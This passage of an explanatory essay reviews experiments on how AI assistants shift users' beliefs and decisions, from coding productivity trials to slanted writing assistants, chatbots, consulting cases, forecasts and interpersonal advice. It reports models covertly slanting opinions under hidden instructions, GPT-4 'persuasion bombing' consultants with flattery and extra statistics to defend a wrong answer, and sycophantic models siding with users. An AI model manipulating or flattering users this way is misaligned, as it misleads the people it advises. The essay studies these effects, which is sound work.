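Programmers can also be wrong about how much an assistant helps them, even when they can test everything it produces. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked 103 people to repair a short Python program. Some saw Python's ordinary error message, and others saw one of two rewrites by a small language model. People found the more concise rewrite clearer and less demanding than the ordinary message. About 60 per cent of those who saw the ordinary message repaired the program, compared with 71 and 73 per cent for the two rewrites. These differences could be due to chance, so the rewrites may have helped a little or not at all.

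The research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). Yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, as the blogger Dubach (2026) points out.

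Testing the code couldn't correct this belief, because a working result doesn't show a developer how long the same task would have taken her without AI. The error is about the assistant itself and could affect how often she uses it, but it isn't an example of pull, since she didn't get the belief from anything the assistant told her about her speed.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The new recruits needed an estimated 4 per cent less time (confidence interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

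METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

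Other methods produce larger estimates but have their own problems. METR (2026) used transcripts from January 2026 to estimate that a coding agent made seven of its own technical staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast at the tasks they used it for. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, because saving time on the tasks people give to AI doesn't make all their work more productive by the same factor. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research* page, where METR also says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

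It is therefore unclear whether developers have become better judges of how much AI helps them. One developer in the second experiment avoided submitting tasks they thought AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. If that estimate was right, the experiment missed some of the largest time savings. But the developer may have overestimated the savings, as people did in the first trial, and METR couldn't check because those tasks never entered the experiment.

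## Experiments on analytical writing and opinion

A programmer can run her code to see whether it works, but the founder of the booking company has no such test for her memo on whether the law should make clinics keep patient records inside the country. Her writing software may also suggest the next sentence before she has worked out what she thinks. Some experiments on opinions study suggestions that appear while people write, and others study answers that people read or discuss with a chatbot.

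### Writing with a one-sided assistant

The main writing experiments use a design from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post, on a mock Reddit page, about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. These participants could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

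When a participant argued firmly against the side GPT-3 was meant to support, it tended to continue the participant's argument, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Even then, GPT-3 supported the intended side in only 62 per cent of cases when it finished a participant's sentence, compared with 86 per cent when it wrote the whole sentence. An ordinary assistant with a mild slant would presumably follow its user's view more often.

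Independent judges rated the posts sentence by sentence. People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

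The assistants shifted the posts by about half a standard deviation but the survey answers by only about a fifth of one (0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). Much of what people wrote may therefore have come from using the assistant's output rather than from a change of opinion. Haste explains part of the effect on the posts. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but the posts of people who spent four to six minutes still differed by about a third of a standard deviation.

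Jakesch and colleagues compared two slanted assistants with no assistant, rather than with a neutral one. The two versions moved people in opposite directions, so the presence of an assistant alone can't explain the results. The lack of opinion ratings before writing is a more serious gap. The researchers asked participants only at the end what they had thought beforehand, and these recollections also differed depending on which assistant they had used.

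### A baseline taken weeks earlier

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues filled this gap in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics to hide its purpose.

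The survey used a scale on which 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range. The fixed list had a smaller effect.

The shift also appeared among the about 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. They chose to refuse, so they may already have differed from the rest. That probably makes the finding stronger, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues accepted fewer suggestions. Those who accepted none should therefore have leaned away from the AI's position to begin with.

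In the second experiment, 1,097 people rated their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the assistant's suggestions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on felon voting and fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant shifted from their earlier ratings toward its position, while those of people who wrote alone didn't change.

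The delay made it harder for participants to remember their first rating and adjust the second to match, or to guess why the researchers wanted both. The stable control group makes it unlikely that regression to the mean or events in the news caused the shift. A general trend toward one party's views can't explain it, because the slants ran in both political directions. The experiment measured opinions only soon after writing.

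Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) write in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that some earlier researchers found an influence from autocomplete and others did not.

### Slanted chatbots and a city budget

Fisher and colleagues studied conversations with GPT-3.5. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a version instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew only that they would be using AI language models.

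In the first task, participants discussed two political topics obscure enough that few people would have settled views on them. Conservatives usually support one, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is legally harder to end), and liberals usually support the other, such as multifamily housing. Participants rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation, which took five messages on average.

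Compared with the neutral version, the conservative chatbot made Democrats more supportive of the conservative topics, and the liberal chatbot made both parties less supportive of them. Republicans who used the conservative chatbot moved no further than those who used the neutral one, probably because they already agreed with it and had little room to move higher on the scale. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger move to the right in both parties.

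In the second task, participants played a city mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They sent a first allocation to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then made a final one. The table shows how much the final allocations changed in the two groups whose chatbot opposed their party.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot (percentage points) | Republicans with a liberal chatbot (percentage points) |
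|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes go in the direction of the chatbot's slant, but the neutral chatbot's feedback also led people to revise their budgets. Compared with those revisions, four of the eight changes are statistically clear: education in both groups, veterans among Democrats and public safety among Republicans.

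In the budget exercise, 48 per cent of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, compared with about 6 per cent in the discussion of obscure topics, where most began by asking what the topic was. Participants may follow advice on an imaginary city's budget without changing their views on welfare, so the budgets are better evidence of the chatbot's influence on decisions than on beliefs.

### Noticing the slant

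Most people in these experiments didn't notice the assistant's bias. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who wrote with AI in Williams-Ceci's experiments called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and that most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. In the social media experiment, people were less likely to notice a bias they shared. Ten per cent of those whose assistant supported their view judged its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose assistant opposed it.

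The slant may be hard to see because it doesn't require false statements or unusual rhetoric. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the budget conversations and found no significant difference in the three chatbots' persuasion techniques. But the conservative chatbot talked more about security, and the liberal one more about fairness. A reader of the founder's memo could check every sentence about the security of patient records without noticing that the memo never mentions the cost to small clinics.

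When Fisher and colleagues asked participants directly whether the chatbot was biased, 54 per cent of those with a slanted one said it probably or definitely was. Their answers showed no sign that recognising the bias had helped them resist it. This evidence is limited because the sample was small and the question came after the conversation. People who felt themselves being pushed may have been more likely to notice the bias, which could hide a real benefit of noticing it.

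Williams-Ceci's second experiment is a better test because the researchers controlled who learned about the bias. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted significantly less than those of people who were told nothing. The researchers had expected the warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. With 1,097 participants split across four topics and several conditions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected a warning that removed most of the effect.

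A warning helped much more in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, where the simulated user could calculate how much to discount each reply. A person who learns that a writing tool is biased does not know which suggestions to distrust or how far her own opinion has already moved. Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need the warning at the moment a biased suggestion appears. These experiments did not test this.

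General knowledge about AI may make people slightly harder to influence. In Fisher and colleagues' study, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their opinions less on the conservative topics. But the evidence elsewhere was weak, and people who claim such knowledge probably differ in other ways too.

### Slants that nobody asked for

The slants in the experiments so far were all deliberate, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong one to find out what was possible. The founder is more likely to encounter a latent bias.

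On the liberal topics, Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans so far to the left that the liberal version moved them no further. They suggest that people had no party line to follow on such obscure subjects. The neutral answers may also have favoured one side, or people may have learned something that made multifamily housing look better. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every participant talked to a chatbot.

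In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested latent bias by giving 1,912 people summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that demanded better representation of ethnic minorities in universities. Some read what GPT-4o wrote by default, and others read the Wikipedia entries. The summaries influenced readers' opinions, though AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* quotes a description of the effects as modest. The same account suggests the effects could build up in people who often use chatbots for facts, but an experiment with one reading can't show whether they do.

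Dolan (2026) explains in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that chatbots can influence readers even when they give accurate answers to neutral questions. But the comparison measures GPT-4o's slant relative to Wikipedia, whose editors also have to choose what to include, so a difference between their readers doesn't establish which account was fairer.

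AI summaries may also teach people more than human-written texts do. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people who read AI-written history scored higher on tests of factual knowledge than those who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles. The same summary could therefore both inform readers and influence their opinions, since readers who remember more of it also remember more of whatever its selection of facts favoured.

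### Factual claims and opinions

Wu and colleagues found that people moved more on factual claims than on opinions, the opposite of what would be expected if checkable answers limited an assistant's influence. In their slider experiment, each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions and rated how much each AI reply had influenced them.

| Type of claim or tone of reply | Average belief shift (points) | Self-rated influence (0 to 100) |
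|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hedged replies | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Plainly worded replies | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Very confident replies | 13.2 | 61.9 |

The gap between facts and opinions is probably larger than the averages show. People who thought the AI disagreed with them moved about 25 points more than those who thought it agreed, and the AI contradicted people less often on facts (37 per cent of the time) than on opinions (half the time). Wu and colleagues estimated the gap at 6.6 points after adjusting for perceived agreement and other differences.

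People had good reasons to follow the AI on the factual task, where it was always right and accuracy earned a bonus. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 80 per cent. The result shows that people accept more help where they believe a right answer exists, but not that they are more gullible about facts, because the experiment didn't test how often they would follow a wrong answer.

Detailed replies moved people about 3.7 points further than brief ones and made them more likely to change sides. A brief reply contained one source and one fact, while a detailed one contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Readers may be right to give extra evidence more weight on factual claims, but on opinions the statistics came from a model instructed to support or oppose the statement, so a detailed reply could be more persuasive without being more balanced.

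Among the tones tested, plain wording without hedges or phrases such as "undoubtedly" shifted people's views the most. This was also the model's default, so an assistant's ordinary style may be close to its most persuasive one.

Even so, many people kept their opinions when the AI disagreed. On the opinion task, the share of participants who agreed with the AI rose from 50 to 65 per cent, a net gain equal to about three in ten of those who had initially disagreed. The share of this group who switched was somewhat higher, because a few people also moved away from the AI's position, but the majority probably did not change their minds. People with strong initial beliefs were the least likely to switch.

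Strength of belief could explain both this resistance and the larger effects in other experiments. Fisher and colleagues picked topics that people knew little about, and Jakesch and colleagues avoided questions on which people were likely to have entrenched views. The founder may defend an opinion on patient records that she has held for years, but take most of her position from an assistant if the question is new to her. The death penalty, one of the topics in Williams-Ceci's second experiment, doesn't easily fit this explanation because many people have settled views on it. But the average view could have shifted without anyone changing sides, for example if people who firmly opposed abolition came to oppose it slightly less firmly.

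### Reading arguments or writing them

A writing assistant might change people's opinions because they read its arguments or because they write those arguments down as their own. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new arguments were the whole explanation, because participants' posts favored the assistant's position from the first sentence instead of moving toward it gradually. This is weak evidence, since the first suggestion could have contained a persuasive argument.

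The fixed list of arguments in Williams-Ceci's first experiment is a more useful control. If reading the arguments were enough, the list should have shifted opinions as much as the suggestions, but it didn't. However, people with the list read the arguments once, before they began writing, while people with the assistant saw them repeatedly, each fitted to the sentence they were writing. Timing, relevance and repetition could all have made the suggestions more persuasive, whether or not the act of writing mattered.

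The people who accepted no suggestions don't settle the question either. They show that copying the assistant's words isn't necessary for opinions to shift, but they may still have put its ideas into their own words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reactive Writers*. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point.

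Many participants described interrupting their own thinking to decide whether they agreed with a suggestion. They often accepted it only because it didn't contradict their views, then added examples from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but took up fake news, mental health and harassment because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Another rejected the assistant's favourable points and wrote a rebuttal, so its suggestions still determined the subject. Participants nevertheless felt in control because they could always delete what they had accepted.

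Trust also led some participants to put less effort into checking the suggestions. One read them in full for the first four sentences, came to trust them, and then began pressing the tab key before reaching the end. This participant resembled a programmer who stops reading code after it has run successfully a few times, but the only test of these suggestions was whether the writer agreed with them.

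A chatbot can shift people's opinions without their writing an essay. Fisher and colleagues' participants only typed questions, but those who used a slanted chatbot still moved toward its slant compared with those who used a neutral one. It is unknown how much writing adds to this effect. Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci names three ways writing could matter. People may adjust their stated opinion to avoid contradicting what they have just written (reducing cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from what they wrote (self-perception theory). Or the arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards, which could also happen without writing.

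The failure of the warnings is slight evidence against the self-perception explanation, because people who know that a tool pushed them toward a sentence have less reason to treat it as evidence of what they think. But people who believe they freely chose every sentence, as Bhat and colleagues' participants did, may not think the warning applies to them.

Two further control groups would help show whether reading the assistant's suggestions or writing the essay shifts people's opinions. One would watch replays of other people's sessions but write nothing. The other would write an essay for the assistant's side without AI. If the watchers' opinions shifted as much as those of people who wrote with the assistant, reading would be enough to explain the effect. If the watchers shifted much less and the unaided writers shifted as much as the assisted ones, writing would be the better explanation.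 Bhat and colleagues' replay tool could supply most of what the first group needs.

### A narrower range of arguments

An assistant may change a writer's reasons for a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself. Bhat and colleagues also analysed the topics in 1,291 sessions from the original social media experiment. In the group with the critical assistant, 18.6 per cent of the suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the finished text were about addiction and distraction. About half of that text was the participants' own writing.

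Across all topics, the odds that a participant wrote about a topic were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested it at least once, and 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people wrote themselves. These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the person was writing. Someone who had already started on cyberbullying would have received more suggestions about it. The difference between the groups is better evidence, since the researchers assigned the assistant's slant at random. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, while people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

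Bhat and colleagues plotted every sentence by its meaning. Sentences from each assisted group clustered in one part of the plot, while those from people who wrote alone spread across all of it. The researchers didn't test this difference statistically. A one-sided assistant would be expected to produce one-sided topics, so the plot doesn't show that a balanced assistant would also narrow the range.

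Research on culture suggests that AI can narrow what people write without being deliberately slanted. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that writing with an AI moved texts toward Western norms. Indian participants described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms, according to a summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). These texts were descriptions rather than arguments, but an assistant that offers everyone the most typical account of a festival might do the same with the case for a law.

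Individual writers may not notice this kind of narrowing. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions, so their essay may have covered more topics than it would have otherwise. Likewise, the founder's memo could gain two good arguments about patient records while becoming more like the other memos written with the same assistant, and she would need to see those memos to find out. Science News reports that Mor Naaman, the senior author on Williams-Ceci's study, writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, as a precaution.

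## Studies of professionals working on strategy

The founder of the booking company can't look up whether selling in Germany will be profitable in the way that a reader can look up the statutes cited in a memo on patient records. Management consultants answer such questions for a living, and in May and June 2023 researchers tested whether an AI model could lead them to the wrong answer.

### A case built to mislead

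*Organization Science* published this experiment as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* in March 2026, and Harvard Business School (2026) looked back on it at the time. The consultants worked at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and used GPT-4, then a new model. Newer models might well solve the case that GPT-4 got wrong, so the experiment is now mostly useful as evidence of how professionals respond to bad advice.

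The researchers gave 373 consultants up to an hour to advise the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company. The consultants had to choose which of its three brands (men's, women's or children's) to invest in to increase revenue, and defend the choice in a note of 500 to 750 words. They had a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. A careful reader of both would choose a different brand from the one GPT-4 tended to recommend.

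About 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI chose the right brand, compared with about 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and about 60 per cent of those who also had a short training in how to use it. Access to GPT-4 therefore reduced the share of correct answers by between a sixth and just over a quarter. It may have misled a larger share of consultants than this, since it may also have helped some avoid mistakes they would have made alone.

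These results don't show how many consultants changed their minds. The researchers didn't ask them to choose a brand before using GPT-4, and someone who gave GPT-4 the files without reading the interviews may never have had an opinion to change. The consultants had reasons to be careful. Full participation counted toward their annual bonuses, and the committee that oversaw their careers learned who had finished in the top fifth.

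### A task that GPT-4 did well

Following the model could also be the right decision. The researchers gave another 385 BCG consultants 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The task had 18 steps, from first ideas to an outline for a business-magazine article about the process. Business students with work experience scored the answers for creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness. In the 2023 version of the paper, consultants with GPT-4 scored over 40 per cent higher than those without it, and those who had done worst on an earlier unaided task gained the most.

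A consultant who distrusted GPT-4 on principle would have lost this benefit. But nobody made or sold the shoes, so the scores measure only how good the plans looked to readers. The graders also rewarded persuasiveness, which favors a model that writes fluently.

The researchers call the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Both tasks are ordinary consulting work, and a consultant could easily be impressed by GPT-4's help with the shoe plan and then trust it on the Kleding task. The experiment couldn't test this, because each person did only one task.

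### What happened when consultants questioned GPT-4

Some consultants questioned GPT-4's advice on the clothing brands. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four co-authors studied those conversations, and Walsh describes their findings for the MIT Sloan School of Management in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the sample as 244 consultants, and Walsh reports that 72 tried to validate GPT-4's output. If both figures describe the same group, only about three in ten tried. Others may have checked the spreadsheet themselves without mentioning it in the chat.

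The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted GPT-4's persuasive tactics into the three categories of classical rhetoric. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for an error while treating it as minor, and showing calculations step by step. Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons and precise figures that supported the original recommendation. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included praising the consultant's point and using "we" to describe the task as shared work.

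GPT-4's replies changed as the consultants kept questioning it. It first gave more statistics in favour of its recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* describes large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants hadn't requested. If they persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mixture of all three kinds of appeal. Randazzo and his co-authors call this "persuasion bombing".

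The pattern seems to conflict with the earlier finding that trained models often abandon an answer when a user objects. The form of the objection may explain the difference. A sycophantic model can agree with a user who names another answer, but a consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify its choice is asking for more arguments for that choice. GPT-4 was also working from a misleading spreadsheet, so rechecking the figures would tend to produce the same conclusion. Under the rule for repeated reports, those further replies should have added little to a consultant's confidence.

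The study measured GPT-4's rhetoric but didn't produce a controlled estimate of how much it changed users' beliefs. That would require ratings before and after each challenge and a comparison group whose model answered challenges plainly. Randazzo told Walsh that users end up persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. These outcomes differ because a consultant with ten minutes left may submit a recommendation she still doubts. The 72 chose to question GPT-4, so they may have been more sceptical than their colleagues from the start.

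Hila Lifshitz, another co-author, says that the whole practice of relying on a human check is "compromised", which goes well beyond a study of one model and one business case. The education technology writer Downes objects that the 2023 model is dated and doubts that the case has a correct answer. He also points out that a model told to validate its answer will defend it, as people do. His doubt about the answer is hard to settle because, although the graders of the BCG experiment agreed on whether a recommendation was correct over 95 per cent of the time, they were applying the answer that the case's designers had chosen. In his point about validation, Downes accepts that GPT-4 defended its answers and disputes only whether to call this manipulation, so a user who needs an independent check is no better off if he is right.

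Kellogg and her colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat. For the Kleding case, that would have meant rereading the interviews.

### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

A model can also supply its arguments before anyone challenges it. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether written reasons make a recommendation more influential. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. For its 2024 challenge on health equity, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from its community screened 48 real proposals, judging whether each should go on to the next round.

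Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and the same recommendation with a written rationale. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal with either kind of AI help than with none.

When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, one that calls for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it included a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the criterion was objective, or based on measurable fact. Experts and volunteers responded alike.

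This fits the idea that AI sways people less when they can check its answers, since a screener can compare a factual objection with the proposal but can only weigh a complaint about quality against her own judgement. The mouse-tracking data also fit this idea. Screeners who clicked more while considering an objective reason for failure were more likely to overrule GPT-4, especially when it had given a rationale. But the screeners who clicked most may already have had doubts, and GPT-4's factual and subjective objections probably differed in other ways besides how easy they were to check.

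The rationales were also poor evidence of why GPT-4 made its recommendations. Lane and colleagues explain that the model produces both the recommendation and the rationale by predicting plausible text, so a rationale may sound like an explanation without describing how the model arrived at the recommendation.

Accounts differ on whether the AI's recommendations still helped when they came with reasons. The consultancy Okoone summarises an analysis that compared the screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. Recommendations without reasons brought screeners closer to the experts, but adding reasons removed the improvement. Screeners who saw reasons for rejection let fewer weak proposals through but also rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. In a 2025 version of the analysis, however, screeners who received recommendations outperformed unaided screeners,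 with or without reasons.

Okoone also reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 in roughly 75 per cent of cases with either kind of help. People who never saw the recommendations made the same decision 54 per cent of the time, so reliance explains only about 21 percentage points of that agreement. The recommendations therefore changed a little under half of the 46 per cent of decisions that would otherwise have differed from GPT-4's.

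Some of that influence was useful. MIT Solve says that AI assistance brought reviewers closer to expert evaluations and helped novices most. In 2025 it received more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand, and it says its tool halved that time while maintaining quality. MIT Solve is describing its own tool, and agreement with experts doesn't show that reviewers picked projects that will succeed. However, tired volunteers working alone also make mistakes, and they would have kept making them if they had ignored every recommendation.

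### Forecasting a share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports on an experiment published in the *Harvard Business Review*. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT on their own or to talk in small groups without it. Everyone then made a second forecast.

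Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the peer group's proved more accurate.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the $7.31 gap probably came from whether they consulted ChatGPT or colleagues. But no group reconsidered its forecasts without consultation, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from ChatGPT raising forecasts and how much from colleagues lowering them. The weight on advice can't be calculated either, because there is no record of the price ChatGPT suggested to each person.

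ChatGPT seems a plausible source of the optimism. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models forecast returns from past returns and price charts. The forecasts extrapolated past trends too far, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. They were also too optimistic, with ranges too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty. Nvidia's price had been rising steeply, so a model that extrapolated this way would have raised the executives' forecasts. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no current market data.

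The executives who used ChatGPT became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overconfidence. This measure is indirect, because an executive who sees a price with two decimal places in ChatGPT's answer may copy the format without feeling any surer of her forecast. The researchers could have measured confidence better by asking each executive for a range that she was 90 per cent sure would contain the price.

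Çelebi also lists possible reasons for the difference, such as deference to detailed answers and a fear among colleagues of looking naive. The experiment didn't test these separately.

### Why a late result is a weak check

The evidence about accuracy is weaker than the evidence that the forecasts shifted. Hundreds of executives made predictions, but all the predictions were about one company's share price, and a sudden rise in that price could have made the ChatGPT group's forecasts look accurate.

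The founder's German forecast is an example of how little people can learn about the quality of advice from one outcome. Suppose she puts the chance of winning fifty customers at 30 per cent, her assistant puts it at 60 per cent, and she thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. If she wins the fifty customers, the likelihood ratio in favour of the assistant's figure is 60/30, or 2, which raises her confidence in it from 50 to 67 per cent. If she doesn't, the ratio is 40/70, and her confidence falls to 36 per cent. Either result leaves her far from certain, whereas when her code failed a single careful test, the likelihood ratio was 1/18. On average, she would need about fifteen independent forecasts like this one to become 95 per cent sure whether her own figures or the assistant's were better.

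Few companies enter fifteen markets, and each result takes a year. By then she has hired a German-speaking salesperson and may have used the assistant for dozens of other decisions. Under the cost-of-verification rule, waiting for the result can't protect the decision she has already made, because she discovers the error only after paying for it.

Some advice can't be tested once it is followed. If an assistant warns a professional against entering the German market and she stays out, she will never learn how many customers she would have won. Likewise, when screeners reject a proposal and it never gets funded, no one can find out whether it would have succeeded. People could therefore trust advice that leans toward caution for years, because they see only the cases where it was right.

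Even a clear result helps someone only if she remembers what she thought before. The researchers had each executive's first forecast in writing. The founder moved from 30 to 50 per cent after talking to her assistant, and a year later she may remember 50 as her own estimate. If she wrote down the original 30, she could at least compare her unassisted forecasts with her assisted ones as both records grow.

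### The same advice for different companies

Individual outcomes are also unlikely to reveal a slant shared by much of the advice models give. In a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, researchers looked for one by asking seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two responses to common business dilemmas. One dilemma was whether a company should use technology to take over workers' tasks (automation) or to help workers do them (augmentation). Another was whether to prioritize long-term or short-term growth. Rogelberg (2026) reports the results in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

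The researchers expected the choices to vary if the models were responding to the details of each situation. But across 15,000 simulations, the models usually favored the same option. This preference often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons. They call the result "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion whatever the circumstances. They attribute it to word associations that models learn from their training text, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

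This latent bias suggests which way an assistant would pull a manager who had no firm view, but not how strongly, because the study had no human users. The fashionable option may also be right for most companies, in which case a good adviser would usually recommend it too. Stronger evidence of bias would come from pairs of cases whose facts clearly favour opposite choices, because a model that gave both companies the same advice would be wrong about one of them.

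The founder could encounter this bias if she asked whether her software should replace clinics' receptionists or help them. An assistant would probably recommend helping them and give reasons that mentioned her clinics by name. Her competitors would probably get the same recommendation if they asked the same question. This is a particular problem in strategy because a plan can lose its value when every rival adopts it.

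Asking a second assistant would be weak protection, because models that share a leaning don't provide independent evidence. One of the remedies Walsh reports for persuasion bombing is to have a separate AI system criticise the first one's output. The same doubt applies to this remedy, because the critic might catch a wrong figure and still approve the fashionable choice.

The researchers suggest using models to generate alternatives and find blind spots, and challenging the models' known preferences. The founder could also change the facts in her question. If the assistant still recommends helping receptionists after she says her clinics can't recruit any, its advice probably never depended on her clinics' circumstances.

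## Experiments on personal advice and self-reflection

The founder of the booking company can change the facts in a question about receptionists because she knows most of them, but she knows only half the facts about her quarrel with the friend who missed her birthday. She can tell the assistant that the friend didn't come or call, but not that the friend had a sick parent, because she has never heard about it. Even if the assistant reasons well, its answer will be based only on her side of the story.

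Even the full story might not settle the question, because people who agree about what happened can still disagree about what friends owe each other. The founder won't learn much from the outcome either. If she waits for an apology, as the assistant suggests, and the friendship fades, the advice may have been bad, or the friendship may have been ending anyway.

A user who asks an assistant to judge a conflict can run a rough check by opening a new chat and telling the story as the other person might tell it. If the assistant sides with whoever is speaking, its verdict is worth very little. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. In 25 per cent of the conflicts, the model told each side that they were not at fault. This fell to 19 per cent when they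 told it to put accuracy before agreement, and rose to 63 per cent when they told it to agree with users and validate them. Some conflicts are nobody's fault, so clearing both sides isn't always a mistake. But the conflicts were the same under each set of instructions, so the instructions alone account for the large differences.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how "social sycophancy" affects people. A model is socially sycophantic when it affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. It can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did wrong that they did what was right for them.

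The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same forum, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The comparison with human judgment is harsher than it looks, because with only these posts, any disagreement with the forum would count as sycophancy, whether it was flattery or an honest difference of opinion.

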